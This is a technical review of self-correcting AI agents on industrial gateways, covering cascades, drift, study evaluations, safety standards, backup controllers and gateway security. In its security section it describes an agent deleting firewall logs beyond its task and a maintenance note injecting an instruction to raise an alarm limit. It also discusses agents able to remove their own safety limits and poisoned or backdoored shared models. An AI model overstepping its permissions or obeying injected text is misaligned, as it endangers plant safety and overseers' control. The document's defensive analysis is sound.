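In a cascade, one device's failure or protective action causes the next. Cascades are well documented in electricity grids, although those involve fixed automatic protection rather than learning agents.

On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure in Virginia took a high-voltage line out of service. The grid's protection cleared the fault correctly, but data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to their backup generators. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 megawatts disconnected as a result. The regional grid operator, PJM, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, its largest event of this kind. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and customers saw no significant effect on reliability. These findings are preliminary.

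An earlier event, in 2024, resulted from two protection schemes that each made sense alone. After a fault, a utility automatically tries to reconnect the line, and each failed attempt causes another dip in voltage. The data centres' scheme counted these dips, typically switched the site to backup power after three within a minute, and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. According to Power Magazine, nobody had coordinated the two schemes. A pump gateway that locked itself out after three failed messages could conflict with a network switch's automatic restarts in the same way.

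The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was far more serious. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how plants regulated voltage. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, that both countries lost all their load on the mainland grid, and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A technician who can reach a pump within an hour would arrive too late to interrupt a cascade this fast.

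A common cause can make many devices fail even if no device affects another. If each of the twelve gateways independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in a month, four or more will fail in the same month about once in 215,000 months. If they all install one update with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious defect, the risk from that defect is over 200 times as large as the risk of four or more independent failures in a month. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

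Updating one pump first protects the others only if the defect appears during the trial. A fault that occurs only at winter speeds would go unnoticed in a June trial and then affect every gateway in December. Local retraining also may not remove a defect in a base model, the general model from which several agents' models derive. The West Murray farms were similarly exposed because they all relied on one manufacturer's controls.

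A plant can limit the damage more easily if it knows which devices depend on which models. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates 17 agents linked by dependencies in a constructed example from finance. When one agent failed its validation, the system blocked the six that relied on it directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept working. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation doesn't measure how often failures spread in practice. This approach also works only if the list of dependencies is complete.

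Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that a supplier can change a hosted base model without its customer's approval. A model stored on the plant's own server avoids this risk, but any defect in it remains until the plant installs a corrected version.

### Drift and stale data in groups of agents

Groups of language-model agents may change their behaviour even if nobody retrains them. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposed that small errors build up because an agent's earlier outputs remain in its conversation history or shared memory and influence later ones. At the pump plant, an agent that once blamed the seals might treat its old incident cards as evidence for blaming them again.

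Rath simulated 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, using assumptions about how agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models behave. The first 20 interactions in each workflow served as a baseline. A stability index combined 12 measures, such as the similarity of answers, the choice of tools and the agreement between agents. In the simulation, task success fell from 87.3 percent in stable systems to 50.6 percent in drifting ones, a relative drop of 42 percent, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task.

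These losses are projections, not measurements from working agents, although the paper's discussion of its limitations sometimes describes them as observed data. Part of the comparison is also circular. The index includes the rate of human intervention, so systems selected for a low index will tend to need more interventions. The proposed remedies, such as clearing an agent's accumulated history or showing it examples from the baseline period, are easy enough to try. But their simulated benefit, a drift reduction of up to 81.5 percent, is no better established than the losses.

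Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, show how stale data could lead several agents into an unsafe action. They reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and also constructed a case in which agents help to set up an industrial drive, the electronics that control a motor:

1. The drive reports an intermittent fault: too much current.
2. A tool returns saved settings from before a recent firmware update.
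3. When the researchers' imagined test repeats the diagnosis, the agent recommends a change before checking which version the settings came from.
4. The agent recommends a higher current limit and a restart, which would take the updated drive outside its safe range.
5. Nobody consults the agent that monitors temperature, and a second restart command arrives through another channel.
6. An operator accepts the remaining suggestion, but the log does not show which settings it was based on.

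A check on the age of the settings would flag the problem at step 2, and a check on the safe range would block the recommendation at step 4. The last two steps show what could happen if nothing enforced that block. In the trace, 2 of 25 recommendations (8 percent) are unsafe, while the permitted rate is 2 percent. Mirto and colleagues invented the combination of defects and chose the thresholds as illustrations, so neither figure is an estimate of a real failure rate.

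The individual mechanisms are plausible, and the case gives engineers a sequence to reproduce on a test bench. Little published work is available for comparison, since only 14 of the 262 papers mainly examined whether an agent stays reliable over time.

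## What tests of complete systems have shown

Each step of the repair loop depends on the one before, so components that work well alone can still fail together. DriftGuard's test on Raspberry Pi computers did not include diagnosis or action, but a few projects have combined more of the steps.

### How SEMAS adapts

Saleh, Pham Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance*, describe a system called SEMAS, which they published in February. It works on three levels:

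1. Edge devices condense raw sensor readings into short summaries. One agent handles signals such as vibration, and another handles signals such as temperature and pressure.
2. A plant-level computer runs two detectors on the summaries. The first is an isolation forest, which gives a reading a high score if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The second takes a majority vote among five detection models. A language model then explains each alarm and suggests a response.
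3. In the cloud, a learning program adjusts the alarm threshold, the weights of the two detectors and the expected share of anomalies. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of trial-and-error learning that limits the size of each change.

The plant-level computer adds up the two detectors' results, a₁ and a₂:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. In the first round of the boiler test, w₁ was 0.42, w₂ was 0.58 and τ was 0.73. If the vote counts as 1 or 0, neither detector can raise an alarm alone, because an alarm requires both a positive vote and an isolation-forest score above about 0.37.

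SEMAS mainly retunes its detectors instead of retraining them. The tuning needs the cloud, so it would stop during an outage even if detection continued. The tuning also needs correct answers to compare the detectors' results with, because the learning program's reward depends partly on measured accuracy.

### The boiler and wind-turbine tests

Saleh and colleagues ran SEMAS on a cloud server with an A100 graphics processor and 64 GB of memory, not on factory devices. The boiler data came from an emulator with engineered faults and included 2,000 test samples. The wind-turbine data came from operating turbines, but the test set had only 100 samples.

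They compared SEMAS with two simpler systems. A static one kept the same threshold and weights throughout, while a rule-based one changed its settings by fixed formulas after each round. The main measure was F1, calculated from precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of anomalies caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Boiler, rounds 1 to 3 | Boiler mean | Wind, rounds 1 to 3 | Wind mean |
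|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.4871 throughout | 0.4871 | 0.9440 throughout | 0.9440 |
| Rule-based | 0.4786, 0.4446, 0.4235 | 0.4489 | 0.9000, 0.9440, 0.9606 | 0.9349 |
| SEMAS | 0.5031, 0.4795, 0.4792 | 0.4873 | 0.9683, 0.9516, 0.9516 | 0.9571 |

On the boiler data, SEMAS and the static system were practically tied (p = 0.94). SEMAS had its best score before it adapted, and by the last round it scored below the static system. The learning program had raised the threshold from 0.73 to 0.80, which reduced false alarms but caused SEMAS to miss more anomalies. Saleh and colleagues attribute the good first round to a lucky starting threshold. SEMAS was more stable than the rule-based adaptive system, which got worse faster, but less stable than the static system.

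The wind-turbine result looks better for SEMAS but depends on very few samples. The published precision and recall fit a test set with 61 faults, although the stated fault share of 45 percent would give 45 faults. If there were 61, the static system made seven mistakes in every round, and SEMAS made four, then six, then six. The rule-based system made twelve, then seven, then five, so its score improved each round and it made one fewer mistake than SEMAS in the last.

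Saleh and colleagues state that they averaged the results over three random seeds (runs with different random choices). However, the published averages equal the means of the three adaptation rounds, so it is unclear how much the scores varied between seeds.

### Comparison with a constant alarm

An F1 of 0.49 is hard to judge without a trivial alternative. Suppose a device raises an alarm for every reading. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of anomalies, s, so

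F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

Saleh and colleagues put the share of anomalies in the boiler data at 36.8 percent. At that share, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.54, clearly higher than all three systems.

But the published figures are inconsistent. The static system reportedly caught 99.5 percent of the anomalies with a precision of 0.3225. If 36.8 percent of the samples were anomalies, its precision would have been at least 0.366, even if it had also flagged every normal sample. The reported precision and recall are possible only if anomalies made up at most 32.4 percent of the samples. At that share, the constant alarm would score 0.49, still slightly above SEMAS and the static system. At 30 percent, it would score 0.46, slightly below them.

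Whichever share is right, the F1 score of SEMAS was little or no better than that of a device that ignores its sensors. SEMAS flagged well over half of all readings, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. Its scores did carry some information, since a randomly chosen anomaly scored higher than a randomly chosen normal reading 61 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the static system and the 50 percent expected from random scores.

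SEMAS's boiler and wind-turbine scores both fell as the system adapted, which undermines the claim that it corrects itself successfully. Saleh and colleagues reasonably argue that adaptation is most useful when conditions change, but they also say that the boiler test contained no such change. That test therefore showed that adaptation does harm under stable conditions, but it could not show that SEMAS recovers from drift.

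A further test removed one component at a time. Without PPO, F1 on the boiler data fell from 0.4956 to 0.4782, which suggests that PPO helps a little. But the complete system scored 0.4873 in the main test, and the unexplained difference between its two scores is nearly half as large as the drop from removing PPO.

SEMAS took 1.2 milliseconds per boiler reading, compared with 1.9 seconds for the static system. The two used different detection models, so the difference does not measure the benefit of spreading work across three levels, and all the levels were simulated on one server. In a survey, five maintenance engineers reviewed 20 incidents and accepted 82 percent of the recommendations when they came with the language model's explanations, compared with 41 percent when they did not. The higher acceptance rate does not show that the recommendations were correct. If most of those alarms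 were as unreliable as the ones in the boiler test, persuasive explanations would have made the engineers' decisions worse.

### Diagnosis by small language models

SEMAS uses a language model only after its detectors raise an alarm. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested whether small models could find the cause of a problem themselves, using open models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families on 60 IT-operations tasks. In 25 tasks, the agent had to identify the service behind an unexpected cloud bill, and in the other 35, the root cause of a failure in a group of connected programs. It could use one tool at a time, such as a log search, for up to 12 steps.

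| Model family | Best model, all tasks | Family average, billing tasks | Family average, failure tasks | Most common problem on failure tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 33.9% | 49.7% | 5.9% | Wrong answer (89% of unsuccessful runs) |
| Phi | 28.6% | 35.5% | 1.3% | Tool error and step limit reached (65%) |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 33.3% | 2.2% | Wrong answer (53%) |

The failure tasks are closer to the problem at the pump plant, because the agent has to combine logs with knowledge of how the parts connect. The best models solved only about 6 to 10 percent of them. A larger model did not necessarily help. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen's coding model both scored 33.9 percent, but the smaller one took 1.5 seconds per task and the larger one took 6.2.

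The type of failure matters as much as the success rate. A program can detect a tool error or an exhausted step limit and call a technician. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous because the run ends normally, so the plant needs other evidence before acting on any diagnosis.

Wang and Woisetschläger ran the models on a powerful workstation graphics card in place of edge hardware, so the times don't apply to a gateway. They gave every model the same prompts and tools, which makes the comparison fair, but engineers who tuned an agent for one plant might get better results.

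### Changing an agent's context

Instead of retraining a language model, engineers can change its context, which is the instructions, remembered cases and documents it receives with each question. At the pump plant, a note that four pumps have new seals could improve later diagnoses without changing the model's parameters, and engineers could undo the change by deleting the note. However, the vibration classifiers would still be wrong, and a mistaken note could distort every later diagnosis.

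*VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that takes this approach to IT support. Agents on an employee's computer examine the problem, look up similar cases and carry out a repair. Fixed rules allow low-risk commands, refer moderate-risk ones to the user and block high-risk ones. A second loop would use the records of these repairs to improve the agents' memory, instructions and search methods.

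The second loop, self-improvement, has not yet been tested. In a ten-week pilot on 100 Windows computers, Ahuja and colleagues used only the diagnosis and repair loop and left self-improvement for later. The pilot therefore provides evidence about agents that act on real devices, but not about self-correction.

VIGIL's results also need careful reading because some are estimates. The researchers matched 60 of the 153 support sessions with similar past cases and compared them. VIGIL reached a diagnosis in a median of 36.5 seconds. The 2.7-minute figure for human support assumes that a tenth of the recorded contact time was active work. The claim that users could resolve 82 percent of the matched cases themselves is an automated estimate, not a count of repaired computers. Users rated the system highly, but only 23 of the 100 participants completed the survey.

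The agents ran on the users' computers, while the language models ran in the cloud. Ahuja and colleagues write that devices can use stored knowledge and local rules to keep troubleshooting during an outage, but they report no test of this.

### Recalibration at a cheese producer

Martinez-Gil, Pichler and colleagues (2025) put a person in charge of correction in *An Agentic Framework for Rapid Deployment of Edge AI Solutions*. They describe the framework's use at Quescrem, a Spanish cream-cheese producer, where sensors measure fat content, acidity, pressure and temperature. A model on a small edge device predicts whether a batch will meet its targets. Operators compare the predictions with actual values, correct the targets where necessary and start a recalibration, which can also run automatically. The researchers successfully tested the prediction program on an ESP32 microcontroller and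 a Raspberry Pi.

The work by Martinez-Gil and colleagues covers detection, correction and human review in a real industry, but its measurements are weak. They report 80 percent less setup time, delays under 200 milliseconds and accuracy above 95 percent, all from controlled simulations. They also claim 65 percent less downtime and 20 percent better energy efficiency without giving a sample size, test period or baseline. None of these figures measures whether a recalibrated model was better than the one it replaced.

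The system also depends on an outside service for its explanations. When a prediction is far off, it sends the sensor values and the prediction to GPT-4o. A plant that wants to keep its process data on site would have to replace GPT-4o with a local model.

### Simulations, testbeds and production

A test labelled "edge" may not involve an edge device. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (Boadu, Kyei and colleagues, 2026) compared local and cloud-based fault detection, but its gateway was a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud that received synthetic sensor data. Local detection took 0.09 milliseconds, and a round trip to the cloud service took 23.1 milliseconds. A real factory would probably be further from the cloud service, so its round trips could take longer. The software can store messages during an outage and send them later, but Boadu and colleagues have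 not yet run their planned experiment that cuts the connection.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability in cloud and edge systems and could determine the type of evidence in 1,003 of them. Of these 1,003 studies, 66.2 percent used prototypes or testbeds, 18.0 percent used simulations, and 15.8 percent used evidence from production. Most of the studies in the production group analysed production data, and only 4.6 percent of the 1,003 reported a deployment.

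Evidence for edge systems is weaker than for systems that run only in the cloud. In the categories that allow a comparison, 26.9 percent of edge studies used simulations, compared with 14.0 percent of cloud-only studies. Production evidence accounted for 10.3 percent of edge studies and 15.5 percent of cloud-only studies. None of the 11 studies in the sample that examined real-world system failures covered an edge setting.

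These percentages describe general computing research, not factory agents. Balasubramanian worked alone and used a language model to classify studies from their abstracts. His database search found only 21 of 62 relevant studies he already knew about. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but moderate errors could not explain such a large gap between testbeds and production.

Field conditions can cause failures that do not appear in a testbed. Balasubramanian cites Hajder and colleagues, who examined a camera system for deterring wild animals. The system ran out of power within 24 hours. Fog and condensation interfered with its solar panels and optics, and harmless animals kept triggering its graphics processor.

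### A fair trial of the full loop

A convincing trial would use the devices, sensors and network of a working plant to compare three arrangements: the original classifiers left unchanged, retraining managed by a plant server with an engineer approving each update, and a repair loop run by the gateways themselves. Comparing the first arrangement with the other two would show whether correction helps at all. Comparing the second with the third would show whether the gateways gain anything by working without a central server, which is most likely when the server or its connection fails.

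All three arrangements should receive the same number of inspections, or a difference in the number of labels could affect the result. Their classifiers can process the same readings side by side, which allows a direct comparison on each pump. Testing actions requires a different design, because slowing one pump changes the load on the others. The plant could switch between the three arrangements every few weeks in random order, restoring the original models each time. Several plants could also take part, each using one arrangement for longer.

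If equipment changes upset the classifiers only twice a year, a six-month trial would expect one such event. The researchers would therefore have to create most of the events themselves:

| Event | Right outcome | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| New seals on healthy pumps | Inspection, then retraining | False alarms continue |
| Worn bearing | Alarm and repair | Retraining silences the alarm |
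| New seal and worn bearing on one pump | Alarm remains after retraining | Classifier treats the fault as normal |
| Loose or frozen sensor | Group ignores the readings and requests a repair | Classifier trains on the bad readings |
| Harmful model from one gateway | Other gateways reject it | The model spreads |
| Power cut during an update | Old version restarts | Pump has no working classifier |
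| No change | Models stay as they are | Needless retraining |

Tests with worn bearings should be run on a test rig or a spare pump, where a missed fault can't damage production equipment. An outside team should choose when the events happen and keep the correct answers secret. Balasubramanian notes that every production report on agents for cloud operations in his sample came from the company that built the agent.

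Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi (2026), whose work Balasubramanian summarises, ran 11,965 fault scenarios on software spread across several computers. Combined cloud and edge systems gave about 80 percent more stable responses than cloud systems when messages were delayed or the network split, but cloud systems were about 47 percent more resilient when bandwidth was limited. Testing only one type of network fault could therefore lead the team to choose the wrong design. The team should cut the cloud connection, split the plant network and restrict bandwidth in separate tests. Some interruptions should last for days, and others should begin while the gateways are voting or exchanging models.

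After every update, the team should repeat some of the earlier faults. Balasubramanian also cites an analysis of 256 incidents by He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in which 38 percent of the faulty software changes made a system less able to withstand later faults. Ordinary monitoring can miss this damage until the next fault occurs.

The results should include missed faults, false alarms per pump, recovery time and technicians' hours. If the team also reports F1, it should include the score a detector would get by always raising an alarm, and report the final month's F1 separately, since an average over the whole trial can hide a decline like the one in SEMAS.

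Testing a system under different loads and temperatures takes months, but even months of operation provide little evidence about rare events. If the system catches all of 59 independent injected faults, the team can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such faults. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, it would have to catch all of 299. Harmful actions are harder to rule out, because the team cannot simply inject them. If twelve pumps run for six months without one, that gives six pump-years of evidence. At the same confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one harmful action per pump every two years, or six a year across the plant.

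## Preventing dangerous actions

A trial cannot rule out rare harmful actions, so a plant needs protection that works even when an agent is wrong. The usual approach is to let the agent adapt but keep the parts that prevent harm fixed. At the pump plant, the fixed parts are the PLC's speed limits and the safety function. The safety function needs its own sensor, logic and means of acting, such as a relay that cuts the motor's power. If it used the gateway's vibration sensor or classifier, a loose sensor or bad retraining could disable it.

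CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in OT advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends that every process that uses AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and the plant has to include these in its safety procedures.

### A simple controller in reserve

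A safety function usually stops the process. Engineers can keep it running by adding a backup controller that takes over before the safety function has to act. Lui Sha described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

Suppose a pump cools a reactor that must not exceed 90 degrees, and an agent slows the pump to save electricity. At the lowest speed the agent can choose, the reactor warms by at most 2 degrees a minute. The backup controller simply runs the pump at full speed, which stops the warming within three minutes. A monitor checks the temperature once a minute, using a sensor that is accurate to 1 degree. It calculates the worst case:

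highest temperature = reading + sensor error + warming rate × (time to next check + time for the backup to work)

At a reading of 81 degrees, this gives 81 + 1 + 2 × (1 + 3) = 90, so 81 is the highest reading at which the agent may stay in control. Each minute, the system takes these steps:

1. The agent proposes a speed.
2. The monitor reads the temperature and calculates the worst case.
3. If the result is 90 degrees or less, the monitor passes the agent's command to the PLC.
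4. If the result is higher, the monitor blocks the command and the backup controller runs the pump at full speed.
5. The agent regains control after the reading has stayed below 75 degrees for ten minutes. Without this gap, control could switch back and forth around 81.

The calculation assumes the worst command the agent could give, so it remains valid however the agent changes. Engineers can retrain or replace the agent and only have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between them, which are all small programs.

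### How the backup can fail

The protection depends on the numbers in the calculation. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong and the monitor still switches at 81 degrees.

| Problem | Calculation | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 + 1 + 2 × 4 | 90 |
| The sensor reads 6 degrees too low | 81 + 6 + 2 × 4 | 95 |
| Dirty pipes raise the warming rate to 3 degrees a minute | 81 + 1 + 3 × 4 | 94 |
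| An overloaded computer delays the check by four minutes | 81 + 1 + 2 × 8 | 98 |

An extra temperature sensor reduces the first risk, and regular measurements of the warming rate reduce the second. To reduce the third, engineers can run the monitor on its own hardware and add a timer that starts the backup controller whenever a check is late.

The limit can also be wrong. If the plant switches to a product that decomposes at 85 degrees, a monitor set to 90 will allow an accident. Letting the agent adjust the limit as conditions change would also let it remove its own protection.

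Commands that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose four pumps cool the reactor, which needs as much flow as three of them deliver at full speed. Each pump's monitor lets it slow to 60 percent, which is safe if the other three run at full speed. One slow pump leaves a total of 360 percent of a single pump's flow, well above the 300 needed. If all four slow down, the total is only 240. The engineers could set a minimum of 75 percent for every pump, which guarantees 300 percent without any communication. But this wastes some electricity, because one pump could safely stop while the other three ran at full speed. A shared monitor could allow that, but it would need a reliable connection to all four pumps.

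A monitor that checks commands also cannot detect when a necessary command is missing. If a classifier labels a failing bearing "healthy", the gateway sends no command for the monitor to check. The pump therefore needs an independent alarm or shutdown based on a direct measurement, such as bearing temperature.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. How that reliability is measured depends on how often the plant needs the function.

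| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the reactor would overheat once every five years without a safety function, and the plant accepts one accident in 2,000 years. The function can then fail at most once in every 400 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2. This level applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the relay, so a certified computer is not enough if the sensor is poor.

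An agent can invalidate this calculation without changing the safety function. If a retrained agent makes the reactor overheat once a year, the same function allows an accident every 400 years instead of every 2,000. After each retraining, engineers therefore need to count how often the safety function acts.

The standard also sets rules for developing software, because software errors come from design mistakes rather than wear. Its 2010 edition lists both AI for fault correction and systems that reconfigure themselves while running as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

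ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives more specific guidance. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second case matches the pump plant. The report also divides AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known methods are sufficient. As a technical report, it sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

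ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1, which they registered as a project in May 2024, will contain requirements. Part 2 will give guidance on the same three uses of AI, and Part 3 will give examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026. The series also addresses how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

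### What testing alone can prove

Suppose a gateway has a constant rate of dangerous failures, λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without one is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the engineers need a failure-free test so long that a gateway with rate λ would pass only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Testing against that limit takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one device or 28.5 years for twelve devices running together. A single dangerous failure during the test would extend the twelve-device time to about 45 years. For SIL 3, the twelve devices would have to run for 285 years without a dangerous failure.

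Even this assumes that the twelve devices fail independently and that the test covers the conditions of real use. Twelve copies of one classifier in the same hall provide less evidence than the formula implies, because a defect that appears only in unusual conditions could stay hidden in all of them.

The supplier of a fixed safety device can accumulate operating hours much faster. With 10,000 identical units in service, it would reach 342 device-years in under two weeks, although it would also need a reliable way to learn about failures. Models that retrain on site lose this advantage because each one soon differs from the rest. Even if all twelve gateways installed the same new version every month, each version would collect only one device-year. After a month without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be as high as three per gateway per year.

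Testing alone therefore can't establish that an adaptive agent is safe enough to perform a safety function. This is the strongest argument for keeping safety functions in fixed parts, separate from the agent. Engineers can gather evidence about those parts for years, and the parts are simple enough to analyse as well as test.

### What survives a retraining

| Evidence | Still valid after retraining? |
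|---|---|
| Tests of the PLC's limits and the safety function | Yes, but engineers must check how often the agent now triggers them |
| Memory and timing tests | Yes, if the model keeps its size and structure |
| Accuracy on recorded faults | No |
| Hours of operation without a dangerous failure | No, unless the engineers can show that both versions behave alike |
| Tests with other gateways | Only if the agent's outputs and actions have not changed |

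The cautious response is to repeat every test that the change could affect. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, recommends a formal review of all changes to OT. Specialists assess the engineering, safety, physical limits, operation and maintenance, and a manager then authorises the change. Staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. Such reviews are usually slower than ordinary software updates, and a group of gateways could not arrange one during an outage.

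The alternative is to review a range of changes in advance. The engineers specify what may change, by how much, which data the gateway may use and which tests the new version must pass. The gateway can then install any version within the range, but any change outside it needs a full review.

This works well for the simple classifier with a single border, normally at 5 millimetres a second. Suppose the engineers approve any border between 4.5 and 5.5. The classifier raises false alarms on 6.7 percent of healthy readings at 4.5 and misses 6.7 percent of worn ones at 5.5. Raising the border always reduces false alarms and increases misses, so testing these two borders is enough to show that neither error rate exceeds 6.7 percent anywhere in the range.

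This shortcut doesn't work for a network with 50,000 parameters. Testing only the highest and lowest permitted value of each parameter would take 2^50,000 combinations and would still miss the values in between. Engineers have to limit the network's behaviour instead. They can set pass marks on a fixed collection of recordings and restrict what the gateway may do with the network's outputs, for example by letting it slow only one pump at a time. The restriction on actions is the stronger protection because it holds for every reading, whereas a network can pass every test and still fail on a reading that isn't in the collection.

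The new seals require a border of 8, far outside the approved range, so the four gateways would have to wait for a full review unless the engineers had foreseen the new seals and approved a second range. Pre-approval therefore suits small, expected adjustments, such as those for seasonal changes, better than the surprises for which self-correction would be most useful. It is also uncertain whether a regulator would accept this method.

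### A guard on the same chip

Some designers want the protection itself to use AI. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a layer of circuits above or below an edge device's AI chip. The layer would run five agents. One would monitor the main system's behaviour and another its hardware, including heat and activity in different parts of the chip. A third would run shadow models, which process the same task in parallel. A fourth, the failover agent, would replace the main model with a shadow model if it detected an attack, and the fifth would check compliance with regulations.

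The hardware monitoring might catch attacks that cause unusual activity but do not show in the model's answers. The guard could also keep working without a network. But Kurshan and colleagues evaluate only the design's space and cost, not how many attacks it detects, how often it raises false alarms or how quickly it switches.

They estimate that the vertical connections between the layers take up at most 0.47 percent of the chip, and that three of the four arrangements avoid this overhead. The 0.47 percent apparently counts only the connections themselves. At the stated spacing of 10 micrometres, 100,000 connections would spread over 10 square millimetres, or 6.7 percent of a 150-square-millimetre chip, though other circuits might use some of the space between them. The extra manufacturing cost ranges from 3.75 percent for more expensive systems to nearly 60 percent for the cheapest, so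 the percentage increase would be largest for the small devices common in plants.

The guard also shares several possible causes of failure with the system it monitors. The two layers are in one package, so overheating or a power fault could disable both. The guard reads sensors on the main chip, and a shadow model that receives the same false vibration reading may make the same mistake. Some versions use redundant sensors, which would help. If the main and shadow models disagree, the guard still needs a way to determine which is wrong, since two models cannot produce a majority.

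Even a small overlap between the main system's failures and the guard's lets many more dangerous answers through. Suppose the main system gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 cases and the guard misses 1 percent of them. If the failures are independent, one dangerous answer gets through in 100,000 cases. If a tenth of the dangerous answers have a cause that also disables the guard, and the guard still misses 1 percent of the rest, it misses 10.9 percent overall, and about 11 times as many get through.

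The shadow models would also keep learning about new attacks, so the problem of evidence after retraining applies to the guard too. The design might become useful for detecting attacks, but a plant should not count it as an independent safety function.

### Securing the gateways

Attackers can deliberately cause dangerous actions, and gateways are attractive targets. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *SoK* that edge devices are much less protected than central systems. Two sets of official guidance from 2026 cover most of the defences. CISA's zero-trust guide covers OT and starts from the principle that no device deserves trust merely because it is on the plant's network. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with CISA and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers agents built on language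 models.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a register of trusted agents. Each gateway would hold its own secret key, and the others would reject messages from any sender not in the register. Sharing one key among the twelve gateways would be easier to manage, but anyone who stole it from one gateway could impersonate all of them.

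The same technique protects models. An engineer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key, and the gateway checks the signature before it installs the file. If anyone has changed even one parameter since the signing, the check fails. A valid signature also proves where the model came from, but not that the model is any good.

Local retraining makes signing harder because an engineer may not be available to sign the new model. If each gateway can approve its own models, an attacker who controls a gateway can approve a harmful model. The group could instead require signatures from eight of the twelve gateways, each of which runs its own acceptance test before signing. This protects against a few compromised gateways but not against a backdoor that passes all the tests.

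CISA considers signatures more important than encryption for most OT messages. It also considers them generally safer, because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages remain readable. A plant that has lost its connection might be unable to renew certificates, but it could still display readings from a gateway with an expired certificate while rejecting that gateway's commands and models.

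Least privilege means that an agent can do only what its task requires. In one scenario in the Australian guidance, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to company computers. When someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. At the pump plant, an attacker could hide an instruction in a maintenance note telling the agent to raise an alarm limit. If the agent has no permission to change alarm limits, the attack fails even if the language model follows the instruction. Agents should also be unable to extend their own permissions. The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude using a language model to slow a reactor's cooling pumps.

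Network separation limits how far an attacker can get. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems and making each zone able to work without outside networks. A data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction, could send readings from the safety system to the gateways and block anything in return. Gateways that average their models need two-way connections, so they belong in one zone with no route to the safety function.

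If an attacker takes over gateway 7, recovery could proceed as follows:

1. Someone with advance authority disconnects the gateway. The PLC keeps running the pump.
2. The other gateways remove its key from the register and reject its messages.
3. They return to model versions from before the attack. This may be necessary even after a brief intrusion, since Wingarz and colleagues cite work in which one participant poisoned a shared model in a single round of training.
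4. Technicians rebuild the gateway from a tested backup and compare the restored files with stored fingerprints.
5. The gateway receives a new key and passes its tests before it rejoins the group.

The third step is difficult if nobody knows when the attack began, so the plant should keep several old versions. CISA suggests that a plant may shut down as a precaution if its safety network is attacked, because a financial loss is better than an injury.

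### Oversight during a lost connection

The official recommendations conflict when a connection fails. The Australian guidance calls for central policy decision points that check each action, but a disconnected gateway can't reach one. CISA wants each OT zone to keep working on its own. A plant can partly reconcile the two by keeping a copy of the rules on site, ideally in the PLC, where a faulty gateway can't bypass them.

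People must then make most of their decisions beforehand. For one of the reactor's four cooling pumps, the engineers might set these limits:

| Time since the gateway last reached the control room | What the gateway may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | Slow the pump by up to 20 percent |
| 10 minutes to 8 hours | Return the pump to normal speed, record data and sound local alarms |
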